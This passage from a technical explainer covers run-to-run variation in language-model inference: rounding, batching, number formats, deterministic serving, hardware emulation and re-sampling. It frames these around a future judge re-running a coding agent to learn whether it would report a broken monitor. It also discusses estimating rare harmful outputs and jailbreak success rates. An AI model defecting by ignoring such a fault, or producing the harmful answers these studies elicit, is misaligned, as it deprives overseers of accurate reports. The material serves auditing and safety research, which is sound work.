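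In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on four types of chip, including one from Huawei. They processed each test question 50 times, together with other randomly chosen questions, and compared the runs up to the first changed token. For about 90% of the most likely tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs. For roughly 1%, it varied by as much as 5 percentage points.

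The large variations occurred when a token's probability was between about 0.1 and 0.9. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but that softmax reduces the effect on probabilities near 0 and 1. If there are only two possible tokens, raising the logit of one by 0.1 takes its probability from 50% to 52.5%, but from 99% to only 99.1%. The pattern was similar for all the models and chips, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion weights. A model that more often gives tokens intermediate probabilities is therefore more affected by rounding errors, even if its errors are no larger.

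Yuan and colleagues point out that a change in the order of computation can also change the sequence of random numbers the software draws. The judge could then have the right seed and still use the wrong number for a token.

### How much the answers vary

Yuan and colleagues tested two models that write out long chains of reasoning and two that usually answer more briefly. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They repeated this in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The tasks were 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition; 500 other mathematics problems (MATH500); and three sets of programming problems.

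The table shows some of their results with greedy decoding. The first two columns of figures give the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, across the 12 configurations. The last column gives the share of MATH500 problems on which the 12 answers were not all identical. Each cell lists the values for BF16, FP16 and FP32, in that order.

| Model | Accuracy on AIME (percentage points) | Answer length on AIME (tokens) | MATH500 problems with differing answers |
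|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 / 5.7 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 | 99.6% / 86.0% / 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 / 6.0 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 | 100% / 87.8% / 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 | 90.2% / 37.6% / 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 / 1.3 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 | 77.6% / 36.0% / 9.2% |

The 9.2 points for the first model amount to fewer than three AIME problems, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. Still, on A100s in BF16, that model solved 11 of the 30 problems in one configuration and 16 in another. In FP32, it solved 13 in all six A100 configurations.

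On MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point in BF16, although its text differed on nearly every problem. So a changed text doesn't necessarily mean a changed result. But stable accuracy doesn't show that each result stayed the same, because newly solved problems can offset newly failed ones.

FP32 did not remove all the differences. For the first model on MATH500, Yuan and colleagues report 2.2% in their main text but 5.8% in an appendix, and the table shows the appendix figure. On the hardest programming problems, the two reasoning models' answers still varied in 24% and 30% of cases.

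They also tested random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 on six A100 configurations, averaging accuracy over several runs for each. With 16 runs per AIME problem, the first model's average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across the configurations. With 64 runs, this fell to 0.4. In FP32, the figures were 1.2 and 0.7. Sampling luck alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 16 runs on 30 problems, so it could account for much of this spread. These results are therefore weak evidence of how far rounding shifts a model's average accuracy.

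A better clue about seeds is that, in FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had exactly the same AIME average in all six configurations, both with 16 runs and with 64. This would be very unlikely unless the runs reused the same random numbers and rounding rarely changed a token. In BF16, the model's average varied across configurations.

It isn't clear whether large or small batches cause more variation in token probabilities. Yuan and colleagues found slightly more with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. The studies measured different things: Yuan and colleagues compared hardware configurations at each batch size, while Fu and colleagues changed the accompanying questions on a single chip.

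### How small chances add up

Even if rounding rarely changes a token, a long run gives it many opportunities. If the chance is p for each token, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one change in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If one token in 10,000 changes on average, a 1,000-token answer has about a 10% chance of diverging, and a 10,000-token run has about a 63% chance. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens is nearly certain to diverge.

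Cooper and colleagues tested this formula on three models, using greedy decoding on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The gap between the top two logits was below 0.1 at about 1% of the 2.6 million positions they measured. In BF16, switching to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by about 0.06. They used figures like these to predict how often answers would diverge. Half of their predictions were more than 1.5 times the measured rate, so the formula is a rough guide and tends to predict too much divergence.

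A rough calculation from their measurements gives a p of about 0.003 for a change of 0.06. That is about one changed token in 300, much worse than one in 10,000. In their tests, between 31% and 100% of answers differed on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and task. Those answers diverged after an average of 65 to 208 tokens.

With 32-bit calculations, the typical change in the gap was more than a thousand times smaller. By the same rough method, a 10,000-token run would diverge less than 2% of the time, but a million-token run would usually diverge. Cooper and colleagues conclude that extra precision makes changes proportionally rarer but never eliminates them.

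### Larger and hosted models

These experiments used models small enough to run on a few GPUs. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to seven models, each through two services, sending each prompt five times on each of two days. Each prompt asked whether documents about a blood glucose meter met a certain requirement.

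All 14 combinations gave varying responses, and 12 changed their verdict on at least one prompt. One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. When asked about this requirement five times on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

Rounding can't explain all of this variation. Eight of the combinations did not accept a temperature of zero, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it, so random sampling probably caused much of the variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at temperature zero, but its verdict still changed on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service, though on none through Amazon's.

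Suzuki also did a more controlled test on his own server with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. When he sent requests from eight senders at once, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict on 5. After he switched on kernels whose results do not depend on batch size, nothing varied. Since he changed nothing else, this is good evidence that batching caused the variation. The counts also suggest that rounding changes a model's wording much more often than its decision, at least when the decision is a choice among three labels. An agent that takes hundreds of steps has many more chances to reach a different outcome.

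### Rounding noise and real changes

In the earlier example, the coding agent had a propensity of 0.7 to choose "report" over "ignore", which is a logit gap of 0.85. If rounding changes this gap by 0.06, the propensity becomes about 0.69 or 0.71. This could change the result of a particular run, but it hardly affects the judge's estimate of how often the agent reports.

A coarser number format for the weights can have a larger and more consistent effect. Engineers often quantize a model, which means storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. This rounds each weight to a nearby value, which stays the same in every run. If quantization reduced the gap from 0.85 to 0.45, the agent's propensity to report would fall from 0.7 to about 0.61, and the judge couldn't recover the original figure by running the quantized model more often. Verma notes that the effects of quantization vary with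 the task and the software.

Changing the number format used in the calculation is less serious, but it can still change a lot of text. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) compared BF16 and FP16 on identical hardware and found that the outputs differed for 49% to 100% of prompts. There is no obvious reason for a change of format to make a model more or less cooperative.

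Ordinary rounding errors don't always average out. With the same context, hardware and batch, the software may make the same errors every time, so a thousand re-runs on one machine could all be slightly biased in the same direction. The judge can check for this by varying the GPU type and batch size. If the propensity to report stays about the same, rounding is unlikely to affect the estimate much.

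When programs that run the same weights give very different results, rounding may not be the only cause. Verma cites a survey in which one reasoning model's accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five such programs. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points. These differences came partly from rounding and partly from the programs' different default settings.

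A changed prompt can also look like rounding noise. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompt changed between runs, and up to 37.6% of answers diverged in a way that appeared to come from the hardware but was caused by the date. A judge who re-runs an agent decades later could make the same mistake if the software fills in the new date.

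## Can a run be replayed exactly, and for how long?

Engineers can now serve a language model so that anyone with the same hardware and software can replay a run token for token. This works only if the original run was served that way. Most runs so far, probably including the coding agent's, were made on ordinary serving software, where the same prompt can give a different answer a minute later.

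### Batch-invariant kernels

In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When they repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result no matter how many other requests the server processes with it, all 1,000 answers were identical.

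They had to change the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers. One of these, normalization, rescales the numbers that represent each token, which requires the sum of their squares. The simplest batch-invariant kernel computes each token's sum on a single core, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small.

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's library uses different kernels for different matrix sizes, so Thinking Machines replaced it with a single kernel for all sizes. The replacement was about 20% slower, and the slowdown was greater for very small batches.

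Attention was harder because its sums grow with the context, and a kernel that didn't split them would be slow on long texts. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. With 1,000 earlier tokens, the kernel always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. It also stores new tokens with the saved ones before adding anything, so the grouping no longer depends on how much text the server had already processed.

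To measure the slowdown, they had a smaller model write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with their first deterministic version and 42 seconds after they improved the attention kernel.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, now both have deterministic modes. SGLang's mode, announced in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), builds on the Thinking Machines kernels. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues timed both modes on two models running on four H100 GPUs. Each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as usual in SGLang's mode, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. The slowdowns were worst when requests arrived faster than the server could process them.

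One request for a repeatable answer can slow down all the others in its batch. *LLM-42* describes a test in which a server was handling eleven requests and only one needed to be deterministic. The server had to use slower kernels for the whole batch, and its output fell by 56%.

Newer systems avoid most of this slowdown by keeping the fast kernels. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that always gives these kernels the same amount of work. It processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch to a fixed size with dummy requests while it generates text. It produced 15% to 324% more text per second than servers with batch-invariant kernels.

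Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The batch affects the result only because the server chooses a different kernel, or different settings, for each batch. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance, and each token then takes 4 to 17 percent longer than usual. That slowdown is small enough that a company could serve an agent deterministically if it expected someone to judge the agent's conduct later.

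Detent can also replay random sampling. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers to math problems at a temperature of 1, then regenerated them from the same seeds in different batches, and every answer matched. SGLang's own mode repeated seeded answers when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but the answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request used greedy decoding or sampled only from the most likely tokens.

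All these guarantees have narrow conditions. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover other types of hardware, kernel versions, number formats or ways of dividing the model among GPUs. Detent's results also depend on the settings the operator fixed. Settings tuned for light traffic can produce different text from settings tuned for heavy traffic, so a judge would have to know which ones the company used.

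There is little sign that commercial providers offer customers repeatable runs. In January 2026, *LLM-42* described deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification. None of the commercial models that Suzuki tested later that year gave consistent responses. Some developers use deterministic software internally. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the software for its V4 model batch-invariant and deterministic from end to end. This helps DeepSeek's engineers but doesn't guarantee that customers can replay a request.

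### Computing in 32 bits

An operator can also make the rounding errors so small that they rarely matter, without fixing the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues found that their 32-bit runs varied far less than their 16-bit ones, and proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but does all the calculations in 32.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the formats on a model with half a billion weights. The model chose 32,640 next tokens twice, once processing each text alone and once in a batch of 32. Batching changed 320 of the choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. They estimate that FP32 needs about twice the memory and computing. Even with no changes in 32,640 choices, the true rate for FP32 could be as high as about one in 11,000, which would still matter for an agent that writes 100,000 tokens.

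LayerCast's results still depend on the GPU. When Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications through it on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, none gave identical results on all three. The differences were about 10,000 times smaller than BF16 rounding errors, so the tokens usually agree. Operators can also lose LayerCast's benefit by accident, because NVIDIA's chips often do "32-bit" multiplications in a faster format that keeps only 10 bits of each input's fraction. They have to switch this format off, sometimes in several places.

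A more basic drawback for the judge is that a 32-bit re-run is a different calculation if the coding agent ran in BF16. Its answers would be more consistent, but they might not match what the agent wrote in 2026.

### Training a model to avoid near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to change the model itself. Since rounding changes a token only when the top two logits are nearly equal, they fine-tuned models to keep those logits further apart. To the usual training objective they added a penalty,

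max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂)),

where z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits and m is the gap they wanted. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches m. They set m to twice the size of a large rounding effect, one that only 0.1% of measurements exceeded, because rounding might lower the top logit and raise the runner-up at the same time.

They tested the penalty on a small model that answers school mathematics problems, comparing it with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. The number of tokens that changed with the batch fell from 197 to 128, and the share of answers with any change fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes happened at the same typical gap as before, because the penalty makes near-ties less common but doesn't eliminate them or affect the rounding. A model trained this way on mathematics was no more stable when it wrote code.

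A developer could use this method before releasing a model, then deploy and archive the trained weights. A judge can't use it decades later, because it would change the weights of the model whose conduct is in question. Suppose again that the coding agent has a 0.7 probability of reporting the fault with the promise and 0.4 without it. The gaps between "report" and "ignore" are 0.85 and 0.41, with "ignore" ahead in the second case. If training widened both gaps to 1.5, the target in the mathematics experiment, the probabilities of reporting would become 0.82 and 0.18. The promise would then appear to raise the chance of a report by 64 percentage points instead of 30.

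### Runs made on ordinary software

Deterministic software makes future runs repeatable, but it can't recover a run made without it. In the Feynman experiment, the model gives the same answer every time when it runs with batch-invariant kernels. At best, that answer is the one that appeared 78 times in the original test, so it would match fewer than 8% of those runs, and it might match none. A judge who loaded the coding agent into a deterministic server would have the same problem. The agent would behave identically in every re-run, which could easily make the judge too confident that it had behaved that way in 2026.

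Results can also repeat by accident. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, the batch had no effect on texts of 512 tokens. On texts of 384 tokens, it changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions when the batch held 8 or 16 texts. If the judge checked only the 512-token texts, they could wrongly conclude that the whole run would repeat.

An ordinary run can in principle be replayed exactly. Thinking Machines point out that the server gives the same output if it receives the same requests in the same batches. The judge would need to know the batch size at every step, how the server divided and saved the context, which kernels it used and on what hardware, and which random numbers it drew.

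The judge might be able to replace the other users' requests with dummy ones, because Zhao and colleagues found that most ordinary kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch of a given size. This would not work for mixture-of-experts models in which requests compete for limited places in each expert. With some methods of splitting attention or combining results from several GPUs, the result also depends on the request's position in the batch.

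Recording the random seed may not be enough either. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that each type of chip has its own random number generator, so the same seed gives different numbers on NVIDIA's GPUs, Apple's GPUs and ordinary processors. Even on one NVIDIA GPU, the random number a calculation receives can depend on how the software divides the work. They avoid this by computing each random number directly from the seed and the number's place in the sequence, which gives the same result on any machine. A company could also save the random numbers themselves.

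Even if the judge has a complete log of what the agent wrote, an exact replay would be useful, because a re-run that matched a long log token for token would be strong evidence that the archived weights, context and software were the right ones. But the judge also wants to delete the promise and run the agent again. The altered run may take a different number of steps, and no record can show which batches it would have shared with other users. A batch-invariant system avoids this difficulty because its output doesn't depend on the batches. If the company had used one in 2026, the judge could compare the two runs without guessing at the server's load.

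### Old chips and old software

Even a deterministic run depends on particular hardware and software. Yang and colleagues note that PyTorch, the most common programming library for AI, guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. They also note that programmers sometimes leave the last stage of compiling a GPU program to the driver, the software that operates the chip, and that an updated driver may compile it differently. If later drivers no longer support an old chip, the judge will need the old drivers as well as the chip.

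Newer chips can't simply replace the original ones, because their hardware adds numbers differently. NVIDIA's GPUs do most matrix multiplication in circuits called tensor cores, and NVIDIA doesn't fully document how these add. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked it out by testing. For 16 products in 16-bit formats, the A100's tensor cores add the first eight to the running total and then add the other eight, while the H100's add all 16 at once.

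Suppose the first two products are a million and minus a million, the tenth is a millionth, and the rest are zero. The A100 cancels the two large numbers first, so its total is a millionth. The H100 lines up all the products with the largest one, keeps about 25 binary digits and cuts off the rest. This removes the millionth, so its total is zero.

AMD's chips have changed even more. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), the first generation of CDNA chips rounded sums correctly, the second added numbers in pairs, and the third aligned them all together, much as the H100 does.

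### Emulating an old GPU

Once researchers know how a chip adds numbers, they can write a program that imitates it on any computer. Badash and colleagues wrote one for three generations of NVIDIA tensor cores that runs on an ordinary processor. It matched the hardware exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, and it also reproduced multiplications of large matrices.

The emulation is slow, but probably still practical. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took about 50 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, a personal computer processor, which is roughly 1.4 billion multiplications and additions per second. A model with 8 billion weights uses each weight about once per token, so it would need about six seconds for every token it reads or writes. At that speed, 100,000 tokens would take about a week, not counting the computation for attention. A larger model would take longer,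 but a future judge would have faster computers and could use many of them.

Knowing exactly what to emulate is harder. Badash and colleagues' method requires knowing which GPU did the original work, and they have not yet covered attention or assembled a whole model. An emulated tensor core reproduces only single instructions, so the judge must also know how the original kernel divided a long sum among thousands of them. NVIDIA does not publish the code of its main library, cuBLAS.

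Yang and colleagues recovered this information for matrix multiplication by feeding the library chosen numbers. For example, suppose the library adds eight numbers in two groups of four. If the first number is tiny, the next two are a huge number and its negative, and the rest are zero, the total is zero, because the tiny number is lost to rounding when the huge one is added to it. If the huge pair is moved along the list until both are in the second group, they cancel there, and the total is the tiny number. The position where the total changes shows where the first group ends. In one multiplication with sums of 576 terms, the method revealed three groups of 192.

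They repeated such tests for three recent NVIDIA GPUs and two versions of the library, and needed a separate table for each combination. Their own kernels then matched the library bit for bit on all the sizes they tried, except in cases affected by a bug they had found in the library. A judge replaying an old run would have to reproduce that bug too.

*A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) describes a similar tool, FPRev, that infers the order of addition from compiled programs. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) builds software models of the circuits, compares each with the real chip on 10 million random inputs, and corrects the model until the two agree. This agreement is strong evidence that the models are accurate, although random inputs can miss rare cases.

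Careful testers can also disagree. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) rejects an earlier finding that tensor cores round toward zero, yet Badash and colleagues later concluded that they do. The two findings may concern different steps of the calculation, but someone would have to resolve the disagreement before a judge could rely on an emulator.

Most of these tests require a working chip. If the last GPU of some type fails before anyone has tested it thoroughly, the judge will depend on the manufacturer's design files, if those survive. *An SMT Formalization* adds that researchers have to repeat the work for every new generation of chips. This is easy while the chips are still in use but may be impossible in fifty years.

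### Arithmetic that gives the same result on any chip

Developers could avoid the need for emulation by using arithmetic that any computer can reproduce. Cooper and colleagues bypass the tensor cores and use a GPU's ordinary multiply-and-add instruction, whose result an international standard specifies exactly. They also set the order of addition based only on the size of the matrices. LayerCast's results had differed between GPUs in seven test multiplications, and for those seven their method gave identical results on all three GPUs. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but it doesn't cover attention.

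Donaghy and colleagues went further and trained a whole model, with 1.6 billion weights, so that outsiders can check the training. Anyone can repeat a step of it on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same numbers. This meant copying the limitations of the least capable hardware. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the training software does the same on all hardware. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the method's running time at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary BF16 training.

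Rhyner and colleagues use exact sums instead of fixing the order of addition. In the earlier example of adding 1230, 4 and 4, a computer that kept four digits instead of three would get 1238 in any order. They train models in a 4-bit format whose products are so simple that a GPU's 32-bit sums are usually exact already. Their software checks whether the sums are exact and recalculates any that aren't with more digits. Over 200 training steps, a model with 8 billion weights came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips. On the AMD chips, the checks and recalculations made each step 12% to 60% slower for larger inputs.

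Adding integers requires no rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports a language model that uses only integers and produced identical logits on ARM and x86 processors.

A run made with arithmetic like this could be repeated exactly after its original hardware is gone, because any computer that follows the same rules would get the same result. But the company would have had to serve the coding agent with this arithmetic in 2026. If the judge converts the archived weights to integers or 4-bit numbers afterwards, the conversion rounds them. Any computer could then repeat the converted agent's run exactly, but it would not be the run in which the original agent reported the fault.

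## Can many re-runs replace one exact replay?

For some questions, many re-runs are better than an exact replay. An exact replay only repeats one outcome, so it doesn't show the judge how likely the coding agent was to report the fault. Re-sampling, which means running the agent many times from the same context with new random numbers each time, shows how often it reports. It can't settle what the 2026 run itself would have done without the promise.

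### Why small rounding errors matter less

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means the output is identical every time. Distributional reproducibility means single outputs differ, but each kind of output appears about as often as before. Semantic stability means the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. A judge who re-samples needs only distributional reproducibility.

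Rounding usually leaves these frequencies almost unchanged. It may change what the agent does in a given run, but the sampler's random numbers do that anyway. Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 500 mathematics problems on six hardware configurations. In BF16, a model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points across the configurations. Random sampling alone could account for up to 1.1 points, so these results give no sign that rounding moved the averages much. They recommend many sampled runs, with error bars, to anyone with the resources for them.

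Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, also restarted coding agents partway through recorded runs and measured how often the agents went on to succeed. At 30 points, they measured this rate twice, with eight runs each time. The median difference between the two rates was zero and the largest was 0.38, which is unremarkable with so few runs. But they used the same software both times, and a judge decades later may have to use different software.

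### When the frequencies are wrong

Re-sampling can't correct an error that affects every run in the same way. With 10,000 runs of the quantized agent from the earlier example, the judge would get a 95% interval of about 60% to 62%, which is narrow but excludes the true figure of 70%.

The original software may also have had a bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a change intended to speed up its servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2, 2025. A judge who ran the same weights on correct software would get the wrong frequencies for that period.

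The judge can look for such differences by checking the new software against the old log. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits at every position in one pass. They add the Gumbel noise from the original random seed to these logits and check whether the recorded token has the highest total. If it doesn't, they measure how far it falls short. Because the model always reads the recorded text, one mismatch doesn't change the text at later positions.

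More than 98% of tokens matched when the only differences were ordinary rounding errors. Larger changes left a clear pattern, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect. When the acceptable runs came from two types of GPU, a temperature of 1.1 was hard to tell from 1.0 on one model. The test needs the original seed and sampling method. Without the seed, the judge can check only whether the recorded tokens were about as probable as expected, and many different texts would pass that check.

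Re-sampling could also mislead if the company ran the agent with greedy decoding, because it could turn up defections that the agent would never have committed. Suppose "report" had a probability of 0.7 and "ignore" 0.3. The greedy agent would always report, but a judge who re-sampled it at a temperature of 1 would see it ignore the fault in three runs out of ten. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

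The judge should re-run a greedy agent at temperature zero, but a near-tie can then distort the frequencies far more than under sampling. Suppose "report" leads "ignore" by 0.02, and rounding on some servers shifts the gap by 0.06 toward "ignore". The agent would never report on those servers and always report on the others. If the judge used both kinds of server, the measured frequency would depend on the share of runs on each, so the judge would need to know how often each kind of rounding occurred on the company's servers in 2026.

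### The case against a single output

Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should not make deterministic inference the norm. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, but a single fixed output shows only one of them. In their view, this makes models look more reliable than they are and can hide rare but dangerous behavior. They accept deterministic software for debugging and some audits.

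One experiment tested 17 models on four language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept when the test questions were reworded. It compared one greedy answer with a majority vote over ten sampled answers. Claude kept 79% to 82% of its accuracy with the greedy answer and 85% to 91% with the vote. The pattern was the same for almost every model and task.

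This shows that a majority vote over ten answers is more robust to rewording than one greedy answer, but the advantage may come from voting rather than randomness. A majority vote also discards how often each answer occurred, so an agent that reports the fault in six runs out of ten gets the same result as one that reports it in all ten. The experiment is not evidence against deterministic kernels, since a server that uses them can still sample ten different answers from ten seeds and repeat each one exactly. Angell and colleagues' results are better evidence that a single greedy output can fail to reveal harmful behavior.

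### How many runs are enough?

The judge can put a confidence interval around any observed frequency. The table uses the Clopper-Pearson method, whose interval includes every true rate that would not make the observed result too surprising. For example, if the true defection rate were 11.6%, 30 runs would contain no defections only 2.5% of the time, so 11.6% is the upper limit after 30 runs without a defection.

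| Defections observed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 in 30 runs | 0 to 11.6% |
| 3 in 1,000 runs | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 0 in 10,000 runs | 0 to 0.037% |

Even if the agent doesn't defect in any of 30 re-runs, its true defection rate could still be above 10%. Confidence intervals for this rate account only for random variation between runs, so they are too narrow if the re-runs use the wrong software or context.

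Measuring the effect of the promise takes fewer runs because the effect in the example is large. If the agent reports in 70 of 100 runs with the promise and 40 of 100 without it, the difference is 30 percentage points, give or take 13. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the margin falls to about 4 points.

Rare behavior is much harder to measure. If an agent defects once in 100,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing no defections in 10,000 re-runs is

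(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905.

About 90% of the time, the judge would see no defections. Yet if copies of the agent faced the same choice 100 million times, they would defect about 1,000 times. The judge would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one defection. At 100,000 tokens per run, that would take 30 billion tokens.

A deployed model also faces many different situations, some much more likely than others to lead to bad behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate a separate probability for each prompt. If a model answers n prompts once each, the chance that the behavior appears at least once is

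1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million probability of producing the behavior, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The prompts with the highest probabilities often account for most of the risk, and a small test may include none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of prompts grows, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer, but it is a wide margin for deciding how much to pay an AI.

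### Finding rare behavior with fewer runs

Because the judge has the model's weights, they can make rare behavior more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues alter the numbers inside a model as it runs, so that it gives harmful answers more often. They count each harmful answer as a fraction of a case, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an answer has a probability of 1% under the altered model and 0.001% under the original, it counts as a thousandth of a case. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of about one in 10,000.

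This method was tested on single answers from models that don't write out long reasoning. For an agent, the judge would have to multiply the ratios for every token in the run, and a few runs with very large weights could then dominate the estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of its sampling to informative partial answers.

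The judge may also want to read examples of a rare defection to see what the agent does. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from a small model, enough to expect 500 examples per prompt of a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 answers. They then tested ways to produce realistic examples with less compute. Prompting the model to show the behavior took little compute, but the examples differed from the ones it produced unprompted. Fine-tuning the model on real examples did as well only after about a million runs. None of the methods produced realistic examples with little compute.

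Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. They had another model reword the question 25 times, and for one version the estimate was 19%. An error in rebuilding the agent's context could therefore matter far more than doing too few runs.

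### Where to restart a long run

If the judge restarts the coding agent from the beginning of its task, most runs may never reach the broken monitor. Suppose one run in 50 does, and the agent then reports the fault 70% of the time. A thousand runs would yield only about 20 useful ones. If the judge restarts just after the agent has read the file that reveals the fault, every run is useful. But if the restart comes after the agent has written that it should tell someone, nearly every run will end in a report, and the judge will learn little about how likely the agent was to decide to report the fault.

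*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a way to find the step in an agent's run that mattered. It treats the run as a structural causal model, in which each action depends on the context at that step and on chance. A scoring rule gives the finished run an outcome between 0 and 1.

The software can redraw an action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the context, or switch to another model from some step onward. To measure how much a step mattered, it keeps all earlier steps as recorded, redraws the action at that step, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times and compares the outcomes with the recorded one.

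Redrawing one step also redraws every later step. Suppose a run has three steps and only the second affects the outcome. If the judge redraws the first step, the agent takes the second step again and may choose differently, so the first step appears to matter. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step whose measured effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, the point of commitment is the second step.

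This rule can't divide responsibility between steps that work together. Suppose a run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. In the recorded run, both did. Redrawing from the first step redraws both, so the run ends badly 9% of the time, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step makes the run end badly 30% of the time, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, which is more than the 0.91 that the steps account for together.

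Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The software starts with every step redrawn and restores the recorded steps one at a time. Restoring the first step raises the chance of a bad outcome by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.30, and restoring the second raises it by another 0.70, to 1. If the steps are restored in the other order, the two rises are swapped, so each step's credit is the average, 0.455.

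Shah tested both methods on synthetic models whose causes he had chosen himself. The commitment rule found the right step in a three-step example. In a test with two interacting steps and one irrelevant one, the Shapley method gave the interacting steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about 0. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are few and the outcome is clear, but not that the methods find the right step in a real run with hundreds of steps. His demonstrations use simulated tools, and he leaves out real tools that change things in the world.

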